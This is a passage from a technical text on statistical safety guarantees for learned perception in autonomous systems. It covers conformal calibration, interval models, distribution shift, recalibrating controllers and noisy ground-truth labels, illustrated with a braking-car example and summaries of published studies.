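Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a step for systems that move to a new environment. Their guarantee has three parts:

- **Confidence in the model.** With probability at least 1 − β over the training data, the intervals contain the true error probabilities in the original environment.
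- **Safety within the model.** If the intervals contain the true probabilities, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **Fit to the new environment.** Given data from the new environment, the probability that its error probabilities also lie within the intervals is 1 − γ.

The third part is Bayesian. For each state, it starts by treating every possible set of error probabilities as equally likely and updates this belief with the new counts. It then draws many sets of probabilities from the updated belief and calculates the share that falls within the intervals. The first two parts give a guarantee for the original environment, and the last two give one for the new environment. The second guarantee doesn't depend on β, because if the new environment's error probabilities are within the intervals, it doesn't matter whether the original environment's were.

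The choice of β still affects both results. A smaller β gives wider intervals. A new environment is more likely to fit these intervals, but they also give the adversary more freedom, which lowers the verified safety.

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that must reach a target without hitting a barrier. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 position estimates in each. At β = 0.05, the verified probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting point. In simulations without a change of environment, the agent always succeeded.

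They then tried to detect environments that they had changed by adding a constant offset to the estimates. The reported fit was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and zero in ten changed ones, where the agent succeeded in 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs. The fit separated the two groups perfectly, but the comparison excluded smaller offsets, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model.

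The reported fit is also the median over all states, whereas the theorem requires every state to fit. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with few data would otherwise dominate the result. They describe the lowest value over all states as a conservative alternative, but even that overstates the probability that all states fit. Because the method treats the states as independent, that probability is the product of their separate probabilities, which for 100 states at 0.99 each is about 0.37. The median therefore can't serve as 1 − γ in the guarantee. A low product doesn't show that the system is unsafe, though, since an environment can fall outside some of the intervals without causing harm.

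The second test used Mountain Car, with 1,008 tiles and 100 noisy images in each. The verified probability of reaching the goal was 0.9991 from two starting states. Both states were already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed.

The model confidence in this test is also lower than stated. The published algorithm divides β among the possible estimates in one state, but not among the states. At β = 0.05, an average of up to 50 of the 1,008 states could have an interval that misses the true probability. Dividing β among the states as well would correct this, but the upper limit for an error that never occurred in 100 images would rise from 5.9 to 12.2 per cent.

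### Compared with a conformal bound and reachability

A model built from error probabilities can justify claims of much smaller failure probabilities than tests of complete runs can. Suppose the braking car's network misses the obstacle in 100 of 1,000 independent frames. With 95 per cent confidence, its miss rate is at most about 11.7 per cent, so the probability of five misses in a row is at most about 2 in 100,000. Showing this by testing complete runs would take about 140,000 runs without a collision.

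The saving depends entirely on misses being independent. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of runs take place in fog, where the network misses the obstacle in every frame, and that it never misses in clear weather. The miss rate per frame is still 10 per cent, but the car now crashes in 10 per cent of runs. The intervals don't help, because they surround the average of 10 per cent and exclude the true rates of 0 in clear weather and 100 per cent in fog. A conformal score for the whole run allows any dependence between errors in the same run, so it avoids this problem.

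An engineer can add some memory to the model by having a state record whether the network missed the previous frame, as "lost" does in the three-state example. This means more states and fewer data for each. For conditions that last a whole run, Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment models, which have a separate set of transition probabilities for each environment, such as fog or clear weather. The adversary picks one environment at the start and must keep it. This works only for conditions the engineer has thought of and has data for.

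The two methods also need different kinds of data. Conformal calibration needs complete runs, which must be recorded again whenever the controller changes. Intervals on error probabilities can be estimated from single images, but each state needs its own supply. Scarbro and Mangal point out that changing the controller changes how often the system visits each state, but not the probability of an error in a given state. The engineer can therefore keep the old intervals if the states are detailed enough.

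That requirement limits the method to systems with few dimensions. Mountain Car has two, and dividing six dimensions equally finely would take about a billion tiles. Using coarser tiles can greatly lower the verified probability of success. When Peper and colleagues varied the tile width for the simulated agent, this probability fell from 0.9998 with tiles 0.5 units wide to 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide. The 0.9998 is also well above the 0.69 to 0.84 in their main results for the same tile width and β, so some other setting, such as the starting point, must have differed.

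Reachability doesn't need a grid over the whole state space, but it can also take a long time, as it did for the racing car. Geng et al. and Peper et al. evaluated the two methods in separate case studies, so their results don't show which gives the tighter guarantee on the same system.

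## When deployed runs differ from calibration runs

A conformal bound for whole runs describes only new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Whether deployed runs meet that condition depends on what has changed since calibration:

- The controller stays the same, and the calibration runs come from that controller in the environment where it will operate. The runs are exchangeable, and the earlier results apply unchanged.
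- The controller uses the calibrated bound, for instance to decide how early to brake. Calibration then changes the controller, which changes the states the system visits.
- The environment is different, because the system has moved to a new place or from a simulator to the road.

Researchers call the change in the last two cases a distribution shift.

### A bound that changes the errors it describes

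In the braking example the threshold is fixed at 15 m, so calibration does not affect how the car drives. An engineer who wants the car to brake as late as is safe would instead set the threshold to 11 m + q, where q is the calibrated bound, because the car tolerates overestimates of up to its threshold minus 11 m. A larger bound then makes the car brake earlier, so it approaches the obstacle more slowly, the camera takes sharper images, and the network makes different errors from those in the calibration runs.

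For example, suppose the engineer records the first runs with a cautious threshold of 20 m, and the largest overestimate in each run is at most 1 m in 99 per cent of them. Suppose also that lowering the threshold by 1 m raises this 99th percentile by 0.4 m, because the car takes more images at full speed close to the obstacle. The table shows what happens if the engineer repeatedly recalibrates and resets the threshold, using enough runs each time to make sampling error negligible.

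| Round | Threshold (m) | Overestimate tolerated (m) | Actual 99 per cent point (m) | Safe at 99 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | Not shown |
| 3 | 15.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | Not shown |
| 5 | 14.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | Yes |

In every second round, the errors exceed the bound used to set the threshold, so the proof no longer justifies the claim. The thresholds settle near 14.3 m, where the tolerance and the 99 per cent point are both 3.3 m. If each metre of change in the threshold moved the 99 per cent point by more than 1 m, the swings would grow instead.

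### Recalibrating after each change

The simplest remedy is to stop changing the controller. The engineer fixes the threshold, calibrates on fresh runs at that threshold, and compares the new bound with the tolerance, without using the bound to adjust the threshold again. In the table, the car with a threshold of 15.2 m passes this check because its new bound of 2.9 m is below the tolerance of 4.2 m. The only assumption is that later runs are exchangeable with the fresh ones. But the engineer has to collect the fresh runs with a controller that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

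Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin that makes the new controller safe before its first run. Their setting is a vehicle that plans around pedestrians, who react to what it does. Let r be the old margin and q the bound calibrated under the old controller. The new margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

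where κ (kappa) limits how much the errors can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. When q is below r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In the braking example, κ is 0.4, r is 9 m and q is 1 m, so r′ is 4.6/1.4, or 3.3 m. The engineer can set the threshold directly to 14.3 m, skipping the unsupported controllers in between. Cautiously assuming a κ of 0.6 would give a margin of 4 m, and braking would start a little earlier than necessary. Assuming a κ of 0.2 would give a margin of 2.3 m, which is too small because the 99 per cent point at that threshold is 3.7 m.

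The result therefore depends on κ, the product of two sensitivities: how much the plan changes with the margin, and how much the pedestrians' paths change with the plan. The paper shows that the first is finite for convex planning problems with a single well-behaved optimum. Avoiding a pedestrian is not convex, since the car can pass on either side and a small change in the margin can make it switch sides. A second version of the method avoids this assumption by searching for a margin that covers the actual change in the plan, but it requires solving the planning problem many times.

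The second sensitivity can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For the simulated pedestrian over 50 steps, the paper's formula gives a value of about 190, even if the car never comes closer than the required 0.8 units. A change of 0.01 in the speed command would then add 1.9 to the margin, more than twice the final margin in the experiment. Under the paper's method, engineers can instead estimate the sensitivity from data, which gives usable margins but makes the safety claim depend on the estimate.

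In the pedestrian experiment, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collected 1,000 runs per round and aimed for 90 per cent coverage. Their margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target. When they recalibrated each round but left out the extra term, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin settled. Coverage was also near zero when they kept the bound of about 0.54 from runs without interaction. Coverage measures how often the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region, not how often the car hit anyone. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so many of the departures from that region may have been harmless.

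A second experiment had one drone flying among five others. The margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m with no loss of coverage, but no method had a collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. The experiment calibrated a separate 90 per cent bound for each of the five drones and used the largest. By the union bound, this guarantees only that all five stay within it with probability at least 50 per cent, whereas a joint score would guarantee 90 per cent.

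Each recalibration also increases the chance that at least one calibration sample will be unlucky. The experiments allowed a 5 per cent chance of this in every round. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, the engineer would have to divide it among the rounds, as when testing several versions of a component. Twenty rounds of 1,000 runs each would also require 20,000 runs.

### Scoring the worst error over every state

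*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) makes the calibration independent of the controller. The robot crosses a room full of chairs, using a pre-trained network that draws boxes around obstacles. The score for a room is the smallest distance by which the boxes must grow so that, from every position the robot could occupy, they enclose all the obstacles it can see. With the stated probability, the calibrated bound then holds from every position in a new room at once, so the robot can take any route, including one that depends on the bound.

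For the braking car, the equivalent is to score the network on images from every distance and speed. The engineer can then set the threshold to 11 m + q without changing q.

Dixit and colleagues assume that the rooms, rather than the runs, are exchangeable, that obstacles stay still, and that the robot knows its own position. They cannot check every position, so they use a fixed sample of positions and restrict the planner to it.

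Requiring the bound to hold from every position makes it larger, because one awkward viewpoint that the robot would never visit can determine a room's score. With 400 calibration rooms, the method is practical for moderate safety targets. For a target of 85 per cent, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 m on each side. The robot can recover some of the lost space as it moves. If the enlarged boxes are right from every position, an obstacle must lie inside every box drawn for it, so the robot can treat any place outside one of those boxes as free of that obstacle.

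With the worst-case method, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with less cautious methods. The comparison method calibrated the average error over rooms and positions, and enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 m. A real four-legged robot, tested in 30 chair layouts, collided in half the trials with the comparison method and was safe in 90 per cent with the worst-case method.

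That contrast overstates the effect of the shift. A bound on the error at an average position can fail somewhere in most runs even when the controller stays the same, for the same reason that per-step bounds fail over a whole run. A fairer comparison would have used the worst error along each route of a fixed planner as the score. The difference between the resulting bound and 0.73 m would measure how much looser the bound becomes when it doesn't depend on the controller.

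### Reweighting the old runs

If the old and new controllers both make random choices with known probabilities, the engineer can reuse the old runs by weighting them. Suppose the old controller picks the car's braking threshold before each run, 15 m with probability 0.9 and 14 m with probability 0.1, and the new controller picks each with probability 0.5. Runs with the same threshold have the same distribution under both controllers, so the old runs can represent the new ones if each 15 m run counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times and each 14 m run counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times.

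With 900 runs at 15 m and 100 at 14 m, the weights add up to 1,000. The new run must also be counted, at its largest possible weight of 5. For δ = 0.01, the runs that exceed the bound can then have a total weight of at most 0.01 × 1,005 − 5 = 5.05. This allows either nine 15 m runs or one 14 m run to exceed it. Without reweighting, any nine of the 1,000 runs could exceed it.

Reweighting the calibration runs requires the environment to respond to each action as it did before, and the old controller must have sometimes taken each action the new one might take. If the old controller always used 15 m, its runs contain no information about 14 m. The weights also multiply over a run. If the new controller is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to make each of 30 choices in a run, that run gets a weight of about 237 (1.2^30), and a few such runs can determine the result.

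*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to decide how far a new controller may depart from one already known to be safe. It caps the new controller's probability of each action at c times the safe controller's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, c = 2 caps the 14 m threshold at 0.2 and leaves 15 m at 0.5, and rescaling makes these 29 and 71 per cent. With c = 5 the new controller is unrestricted. The method starts with a small c and raises it until the weighted estimate of the risk would exceed δ.

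Choosing c from the same data that measure the risk would normally bias the estimate downwards. The paper's theorem accounts for this with an extra term. For a loss that is either 0 or 1 and δ below one half, the risk is at most

δ + (1 − δ)s,

where s is the average relative change in c when one calibration item replaces another. If s is 5 per cent, a claim of 1 per cent risk becomes a claim of 6 per cent. Small failure probabilities therefore need a choice of c that hardly depends on any single run. The guarantee is also marginal.

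None of the experiments involved vehicles. In one, a learner chose training examples from three data sets while avoiding forbidden ones. It kept the risk at the target of 20 per cent, and its predictions were sometimes better than without the limit. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a test problem modelled on protein design. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were infeasible, and limits above 60 per cent gave the best results. Prinster and colleagues approximated the weights because computing them exactly over several rounds was intractable, so these tests don't fully meet the theorem's conditions.

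### Allowing for every nearby distribution

None of these remedies helps when the environment changes in an unknown way. The engineer can instead assume that the new distribution is within a chosen distance of the old one and enlarge the bound to cover every distribution within that distance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) does this for monitors that predict violations while a system runs, but the calculation applies to any score.

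The simplest measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is at most d, a score above q is at most d more probable in the new environment than in the old. Calibrating at δ − d therefore keeps the new risk within δ. The bound is the score in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ + d)⌉,

and it is finite only if N ≥ (1 − δ + d)/(δ − d). With 999 braking runs, δ = 0.01 and d = 0.005, the position moves from 990 to 995, and the minimum number of runs rises from 99 to 199. If d reaches δ, no amount of data gives a finite bound. The white lorries from the earlier example show why. If they appear in 1 per cent of drives but in none of the calibration runs, d is at least 0.01, and the calibration scores contain no information about the error in that 1 per cent.

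The formula of Zhao and colleagues also covers other distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For that one, the engineer calibrates at the δ′ below δ that solves

δ ln(δ/δ′) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′)) = d.

With δ and d both 0.01, δ′ is about 0.0016, which requires roughly 630 calibration runs. Given enough data, the bound stays finite for any finite d, but only because the assumption is stronger. The divergence is infinite if the new environment contains anything that had zero probability in the old one, so assuming a finite d means assuming that no such thing, for example a white lorry, will appear.

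In one test, the altitude of a simulated F-16 had random noise with a standard deviation of 3 ft during calibration and 3.5 ft in deployment. The total variation distance between the two score distributions was 0.142. With 2,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, adjusting for this shift makes the bound the 1,885th smallest calibration score instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, the adjusted bound reached the 80 per cent coverage target and the ordinary one did not.

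A single distance d for the whole environment has to be large enough for the region where the distributions differ most. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) apply the same correction separately to small regions, each of which groups similar starting situations and similar plans. In their system, a car plans its speed over a crossing and a network predicts how pedestrians will react. They assume that the error distribution changes by at most L, in total variation, per unit of distance between two points in a region. They then replace d with LΔ, where Δ is the region's diameter.

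This assumption covers a controller that reacts to the bound, because every situation in the region has an error distribution within LΔ of the calibration average. The bound therefore holds wherever in the region the controller steers. But the assumption can fail where behaviour changes abruptly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who switches from yielding to crossing.

The simulation used 200,000 calibration samples and δ = 0.15. With L set to zero, which gives ordinary conformal prediction within each region, about 3.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Raising L cut this to 0.3 per cent. Making the regions larger raised the collision rate, because plentiful data from slow driving diluted the larger errors at high speed.

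The guarantee covers each predicted moment separately, so it doesn't give the whole-run bound that the joining theorem needs. With δ = 0.15 and ten moments, the union bound on the failure probability is 1.5, which guarantees nothing. The low collision rate therefore comes partly from precautions that the theorem does not account for, such as replanning every 0.1 s.

### From the simulator to the world

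Simulators make large calibration sets easy to collect, but an engineer then has to state how far the simulator is from reality. If that gap is measured by total variation distance, even a small shift can rule out a useful claim. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a robot arm picks up a box from a random point in a square with 20 cm sides, and the shift moves the square by 1 cm in each direction. The two squares overlap over 90.25 per cent of their area, so the distance between the starting distributions is 0.0975. That distance alone rules out a claim with δ = 0.05, although the arm may handle both squares equally well.

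The distance between the two distributions of scores can't be larger than the distance between the two distributions of runs, and it may be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate it from scores, using samples of 800 runs. But this requires runs from the new environment, and an engineer who has 800 of them can calibrate on those instead. The method is most useful when the limit on the distance comes from another source, such as the known tolerances of a sensor. Peper and colleagues' Bayesian check of a new environment, described in the previous section, also needs new data.

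Dixit and colleagues calibrated the four-legged robot's 0.73 m bound in simulation, and 27 of its 30 real-world trials were safe. That result is consistent with the 85 per cent target, but 30 trials are too few to confirm that the guarantee carried over from simulation. With three failures in 30, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 24 per cent, above the 15 per cent that the target allows.

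### Why controlling the average error rate is not enough

Adaptive conformal methods assume nothing about how the data arise. They adjust the bound during operation, raising it after each error that exceeds it and lowering it slightly after each one that doesn't. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, prove that in any window of W steps the share of misses is at most

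δ + (B + η)/(ηW),

where B is the largest possible score and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustments. This holds for every possible sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary.

However, the joining theorem needs a limit on the probability that a run contains any miss, and a limit on the average miss rate does not provide one. With δ = 0.05 and η equal to a tenth of B, the second term is 11/W, so the guarantee allows 12 misses over the braking car's 30 estimates. Five misses in the wrong places are enough for a collision. A longer record does not help, because one miss in every run is a rate of only 1 in 30, which is below 5 per cent, yet every run then breaks the bound and the proof covers none of them.

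A rule can achieve 95% average coverage with useless bounds, by setting the error bound to infinity at 19 steps out of 20 and below zero at the twentieth. Practical methods don't behave like this, but the theorem does not exclude it.

An engineer could instead update the bound once per run and count the run as a miss if any error in it exceeded the bound. At most about 5.1 per cent of 10,000 runs would then be misses, whatever the weather. This limit is useful to a fleet operator, but it does not give the probability of a miss on the next run, since the same formula allows 11 misses in a row, for instance when fog first arrives. The bound may also rise above the tolerance in the proof, and the car then needs another way to stay safe.

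Huang and colleagues switch to a cautious controller when the predicted danger plus the current bound is too high. Their guarantee on the average assumes that the controller makes few errors once the bound has been high for long enough, and that the system soon learns the true values of what it predicted. In simulated motorway driving, each run ended after a collision or at 40 seconds. When the permitted speed rose from 30 to 50 m/s, the fast controller's average run fell from 33.6 to 13.3 seconds, while the switching controller's fell only from 38.7 to 34.9. The switching controller drove more slowly, averaging 25 m/s compared with the fast controller's 36.

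The adjustment is also delayed, because the method has to measure errors before it can respond to them. In the crossing simulation, Wang and colleagues found that an adaptive bound did not change for the first ten steps, until the first predictions could be checked. With five pedestrians and the simpler of two vehicle models, the adaptive method completed 92.5 per cent of 200 runs safely, compared with 99.5 per cent for the region-wise bound. With the other vehicle model, both methods completed every run.

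## Calibration against imperfect ground truth

Every score so far compares an estimate with the true value, which somebody has to supply. A simulator provides it exactly. On a road or in a laboratory, engineers rely on a reference that can itself be wrong:

- People mark the objects in recorded images, but they overlook some and misplace others.
- Motion-capture cameras track markers on a robot very precisely, but only in a room that has the cameras.
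- Satellite positioning works outdoors, but it becomes less accurate near tall buildings and fails in tunnels.
- A larger model, too slow to run in the car, can label the recordings afterwards. This is cheap, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the network it is checking.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, explicitly make the usual assumption that the full true state is available during calibration, and they limit their method to settings where such data exist. Their safety filter uses an estimated state and keeps the system clear of obstacles, which it enlarges by a calibrated error bound.

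If the reference is wrong, the conformal theorem still holds, but the calibrated bound applies to the component's deviation from the reference, and the safety proof requires a bound on its deviation from the truth.

### Correcting for errors in the reference

For each estimate,

estimate − truth = (estimate − reference) + (reference − truth).

Calibration measures only the first difference, so the second needs a limit of its own. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − γ (gamma), the reference stays within η (eta) of the truth throughout a run. If it does, and the disagreement stays within q, the true error is at most q + η. By the union bound,

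P(the true error exceeds q + η at some step) ≤ δ + γ.

In the braking example, q is 3.1 m and δ is 0.01. With η = 0.3 m and γ = 0.001, the largest overestimate in the next run is at most 3.4 m with probability at least 98.9 per cent. This bound is still below the 4 m tolerance, so the car stops in time with at least that probability. If the proof comes first, the engineer subtracts η from the tolerance and counts the runs in which the disagreement exceeded 3.7 m.

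The new run does not need to carry a reference. It only has to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, including the readings that a reference would have given. The argument also holds if some references in the calibration data are bad. With γ = 0.001, about one of the 999 runs will have a reference that is off by more than 0.3 m, but its score still correctly measures the disagreement with that reference, and q only has to bound this disagreement.

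γ applies to whole runs, so it can be much larger than the error rate of single labels. Romano's slides *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2023) cite an analysis of ten widely used data sets in which 3.4 per cent of labels were wrong on average. If distance labels had independent errors at that rate, about 65 per cent of runs with 30 estimates would contain at least one wrong label. A specification such as "accurate to 0.3 m in 95 per cent of readings" therefore doesn't provide γ.

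Small faults in the recording equipment can also produce reference errors as large as η. At 10 m/s, a reference reading taken 0.03 s before the image it is paired with is 0.3 m too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that γ is at most 0.001, an engineer needs 2,995 runs measured against a better reference, none with an error above η. An engineer who has that many runs could calibrate on them directly, so the correction is most useful when γ comes from another source, such as the physics of the instrument.

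### When random errors only widen the bound

In many cases the correction is unnecessary because random errors in the reference already make the bound larger. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* that a bound calibrated on the recorded scores covers the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if, for every level t, the recorded score exceeds t at least as often as the true score does. They prove that this coverage holds, for example, when the reference adds independent noise that is symmetric around zero, the true value given the input has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and the prediction interval contains that distribution's median.

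The experiments by Einbinder and colleagues mostly agree. In one, they calibrated an image classifier on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5 per cent of images. Coverage of the majority label was about 93 per cent, against a target of 90. In another, which used photographs of everyday scenes, individual annotators missed or wrongly added an average of 1.75 labels per image. Calibration on 105 of these images still kept the share of missed objects, measured against the data set's own labels, within its limit.

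Noise in the calibration labels can make conformal intervals considerably wider. Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, estimated people's ages from medical images after adding noise to the calibration labels. The noise had a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages. On chest X-rays, ordinary calibration with the noisy labels gave 96.1 per cent coverage instead of 90, and its intervals were 64 per cent wider than those from clean labels.

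They then used the known noise distribution to estimate coverage on clean labels, and shrank the intervals to match. With the correct noise level, coverage was 90.6 per cent. When they assumed a noise level a quarter too high, it fell to 88.5 per cent. Overstating the noise is therefore the unsafe mistake, because some of the network's own error is then treated as label noise. Their way of estimating the noise could encourage this mistake, because it takes the cases where the network's predicted uncertainty is lowest and counts all of that uncertainty as label noise. In their tests the estimates were slightly high, at 0.205 for a true value of 0.2 and 0.314 for 0.3, though coverage stayed at 90 per cent or above.

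Corrections for classifiers make stronger assumptions about the noise. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that a known or estimated share of labels was replaced by classes drawn uniformly at random. The recorded scores then mix clean and random ones, and the method removes the random part. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a similar correction to bounds that adapt during operation, and also needs a known rate of uniform noise. Human labelling errors are rarely uniform, because people are more likely to confuse a lorry with a van than with a tree.

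### When reference errors make the bound too small

A constant bias in the ground truth can hide errors. A satellite receiver measures the position of its antenna, so the engineer must subtract the distance from the antenna to the front bumper to get the reference distance. If the engineer enters a value that is 1 m too small, every reference distance is 1 m too long, and every overestimate looks 1 m smaller than it is. A calibrated bound of 3.1 m then corresponds to a true bound of 4.1 m, which is above the tolerance.

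Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, an earlier version of the same work, found three kinds of noise that reduced coverage below its 90 per cent target in simulations:

- Noise that always pushed the labels upwards.
- Noise that pulled the labels towards their average. Software that smooths a recorded track too heavily could have a similar effect, by removing the sudden movements that an estimator finds hardest to follow.
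- Noise that gave items from the rarest classes the label of the most common one, as when a doctor records an unusual condition as normal.

No general theorem can rule out such cases. The 2024 paper proves that, for any noise that changes the label distribution, there is a score for which calibrating on noisy labels gives lower coverage than calibrating on clean ones. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that coverage of noisy labels does not by itself guarantee coverage of the true ones, and relies on conditions about how the noisy and true scores compare. An engineer can't check these conditions from the noisy scores alone.

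### Errors that the reference and the component share

The most dangerous reference errors are those that match the component's own. If the network and the reference are both 5 m too high, their disagreement is zero. More generally, for a single estimate,

variance of the disagreement = σₑ² + σᵣ² − 2cσₑσᵣ,

where σₑ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of the component's error and the reference's error, and c is their correlation. The table shows the effect when σₑ is 1 m.

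| σᵣ | Correlation c | Standard deviation of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0 | 1.04 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.5 | 0.89 m |
| 1 m | 0 | 1.41 m |
| 1 m | 0.8 | 0.63 m |

If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the calibrated bound changes in the same proportion. An accurate reference therefore changes the bound little, even when its errors are correlated with the component's. If the reference is as inaccurate as the component and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bound is 37 per cent too small. A larger model trained on similar images could easily be such a reference. Choosing a different kind of model would not necessarily help, as Li's experiment with security agents showed.

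A network can also learn a bias from its training labels, and its predictions then agree with calibration labels that have the same bias. In Einbinder and colleagues' simulations with upward noise, the intervals covered too few true values when the same kind of noise affected both the training and the calibration labels. Coverage met its target when they trained the model on clean labels and left the noise only in the calibration labels.

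In the extreme case, the annotator and the detector both miss an obstacle. Dixit and colleagues calibrated their enlarged obstacle boxes against true boxes from a simulator. In a hand-labelled room, if the annotator overlooked a chair, calibration would not enlarge the boxes to account for the detector's error on that chair, however large the error.

Suppose the braking car's network misses a white lorry throughout the approach in 2 per cent of runs, and the annotators, who work from the same images, overlook it in four out of five of those runs. The data then show a miss in only 0.4 per cent of runs, or about four in 999. At δ = 0.01, nine runs may exceed the bound, so calibration will almost always return a bound too small to cover the missed lorries. The engineer would then claim that the car is safe with 99 per cent probability, although it crashes in at least 2 per cent of runs.

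The correction from the start of this section still works here, because the union bound allows any dependence between the two kinds of error. The annotators are wrong in at least 1.6 per cent of runs, so a valid γ is at least 0.016 and the claimed probability of safety is at most 97.4 per cent. But comparing the network with the annotations cannot reveal this γ, because the two agree in the runs where both are wrong. Finding γ requires a source that fails for different reasons, such as a laser scan or an on-site measurement.

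### When experts disagree about the label

Sometimes there is no single true label. Dermatologists looking at the same photograph may suggest different conditions, and asking more of them may not resolve the disagreement. Data sets usually record the majority vote. If 70 per cent of experts say A and 30 per cent say B, a prediction set containing only A always includes the majority label, but it includes a randomly chosen expert's answer only 70 per cent of the time.

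Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in a study of skin conditions in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. They used the voted labels to calibrate prediction sets for 72 per cent coverage, but coverage fell short by an average of 10 per cent when measured against the experts' annotations. The reverse happened in the experiment where calibrating on one annotator's labels gave 93 per cent coverage of the majority vote. A single annotator's answers vary more than the vote, so calibrating on them produces larger sets, while calibrating on the vote produces sets too small to reflect the experts' full range of opinion.

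To fix this, they draw several labels for each image, in proportion to the experts' opinions, and calibrate on all of them. This closed the gap in their study. But labels for the same image are not separate exchangeable items, and *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that averaging the resulting p-values guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2δ. It also shows that e-values, another measure of statistical evidence, restore 1 − δ. Both methods guarantee coverage only of what experts would say about a new case, and the experts could all be wrong.

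A simpler rule for a safety proof is to score each run against the least favourable annotation. If three people place the near edge of an obstacle at 14, 15 and 16 m and the network reports 17 m, the overestimate is 3 m. The bound then holds for all three annotators at once, and for the truth whenever the true distance is at least their smallest answer.

### Checking only some of the labels

Careful labels are expensive, so engineers often check only part of the data. They commonly recheck the labels that differ from the network's output. This can correct many mistakes, but it misses every error that the network and the labels share. In the white-lorry example, engineers would recheck the four recorded misses but none of the 16 or so that the annotators also overlooked. If they instead checked 300 randomly chosen runs against an independent source, they would find at least one of those shared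 misses more than 99 per cent of the time.

Better labels allow tighter bounds. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reduced the share of wrong labels in one calibration set from 4.6 per cent to below 0.9 per cent. The prediction sets became smaller, and coverage stayed above the 90 per cent target.

Calibration doesn't always require knowing every score exactly. In the braking example, q is the 990th smallest of 999 scores, so it is enough to know that 990 scores are at most 3.1 m and that ten are at least 3.1 m. The amount by which the worst nine exceed 3.1 m doesn't affect q. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact for tasks where each input comes with a ranked list of candidates, such as proposed solutions to a mathematics problem. The score is the position of the first acceptable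 candidate, and finding it means checking candidates one at a time.

Yu and colleagues' method checks the first candidate for every problem, then the second for every problem still unresolved, and so on. Each check narrows the range in which a score can lie. Checking stops when the remaining checks could not change the threshold, so the result is the same as with complete checking. On 300 mathematics problems with solutions from one small language model, the method needed an average of 1,523 checks for a target of 80 per cent coverage, compared with 8,420 for complete checking. At 90 per cent coverage it needed 5,085 instead of 8,451, because fewer searches can be stopped early when the threshold is higher. The saving would probably be smaller still at the 99 per cent or more that safety claims need. Yu and colleagues also treat the result of every check as correct and do not analyse checking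 errors.

Part of their proof applies to missing labels in general. Replacing a score with one at least as large never lowers the threshold, so the guarantee still holds if each run without a usable reference gets an infinite score. If five of the 999 braking runs lost their satellite signal, their infinite scores would take five of the nine places above q, and q would be the fifth largest measured score instead of the tenth.

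Leaving out runs with no reference is safe only if the missing references are unrelated to the errors. Signal loss in tunnels is related to them, because tunnels are dark and the camera is also likely to do badly there. Without those runs, the guarantee covers only runs in which the reference would have worked. If 2 per cent of runs have no reference and all of them might exceed the bound, a claimed 1 per cent probability of exceeding it becomes almost 3 per cent.

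### What to report about the reference

A composite claim should include η and γ for whole runs and the evidence for them. That evidence may be an instrument's specification, a comparison with a better instrument, or agreement between annotators. Agreement is the weakest of these because annotators can share a mistake. Where safety depends on errors in one direction, the claim should also include the direction in which the reference tends to be wrong.

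The safety claim should list what the ground-truth reference shares with the learned component, including sensors, images, training labels and annotators. If any labels are missing, it should give the number of runs affected, the reasons, and whether the engineer excluded those runs or gave them infinite scores. If people rechecked some labels, it should include how they chose those labels.

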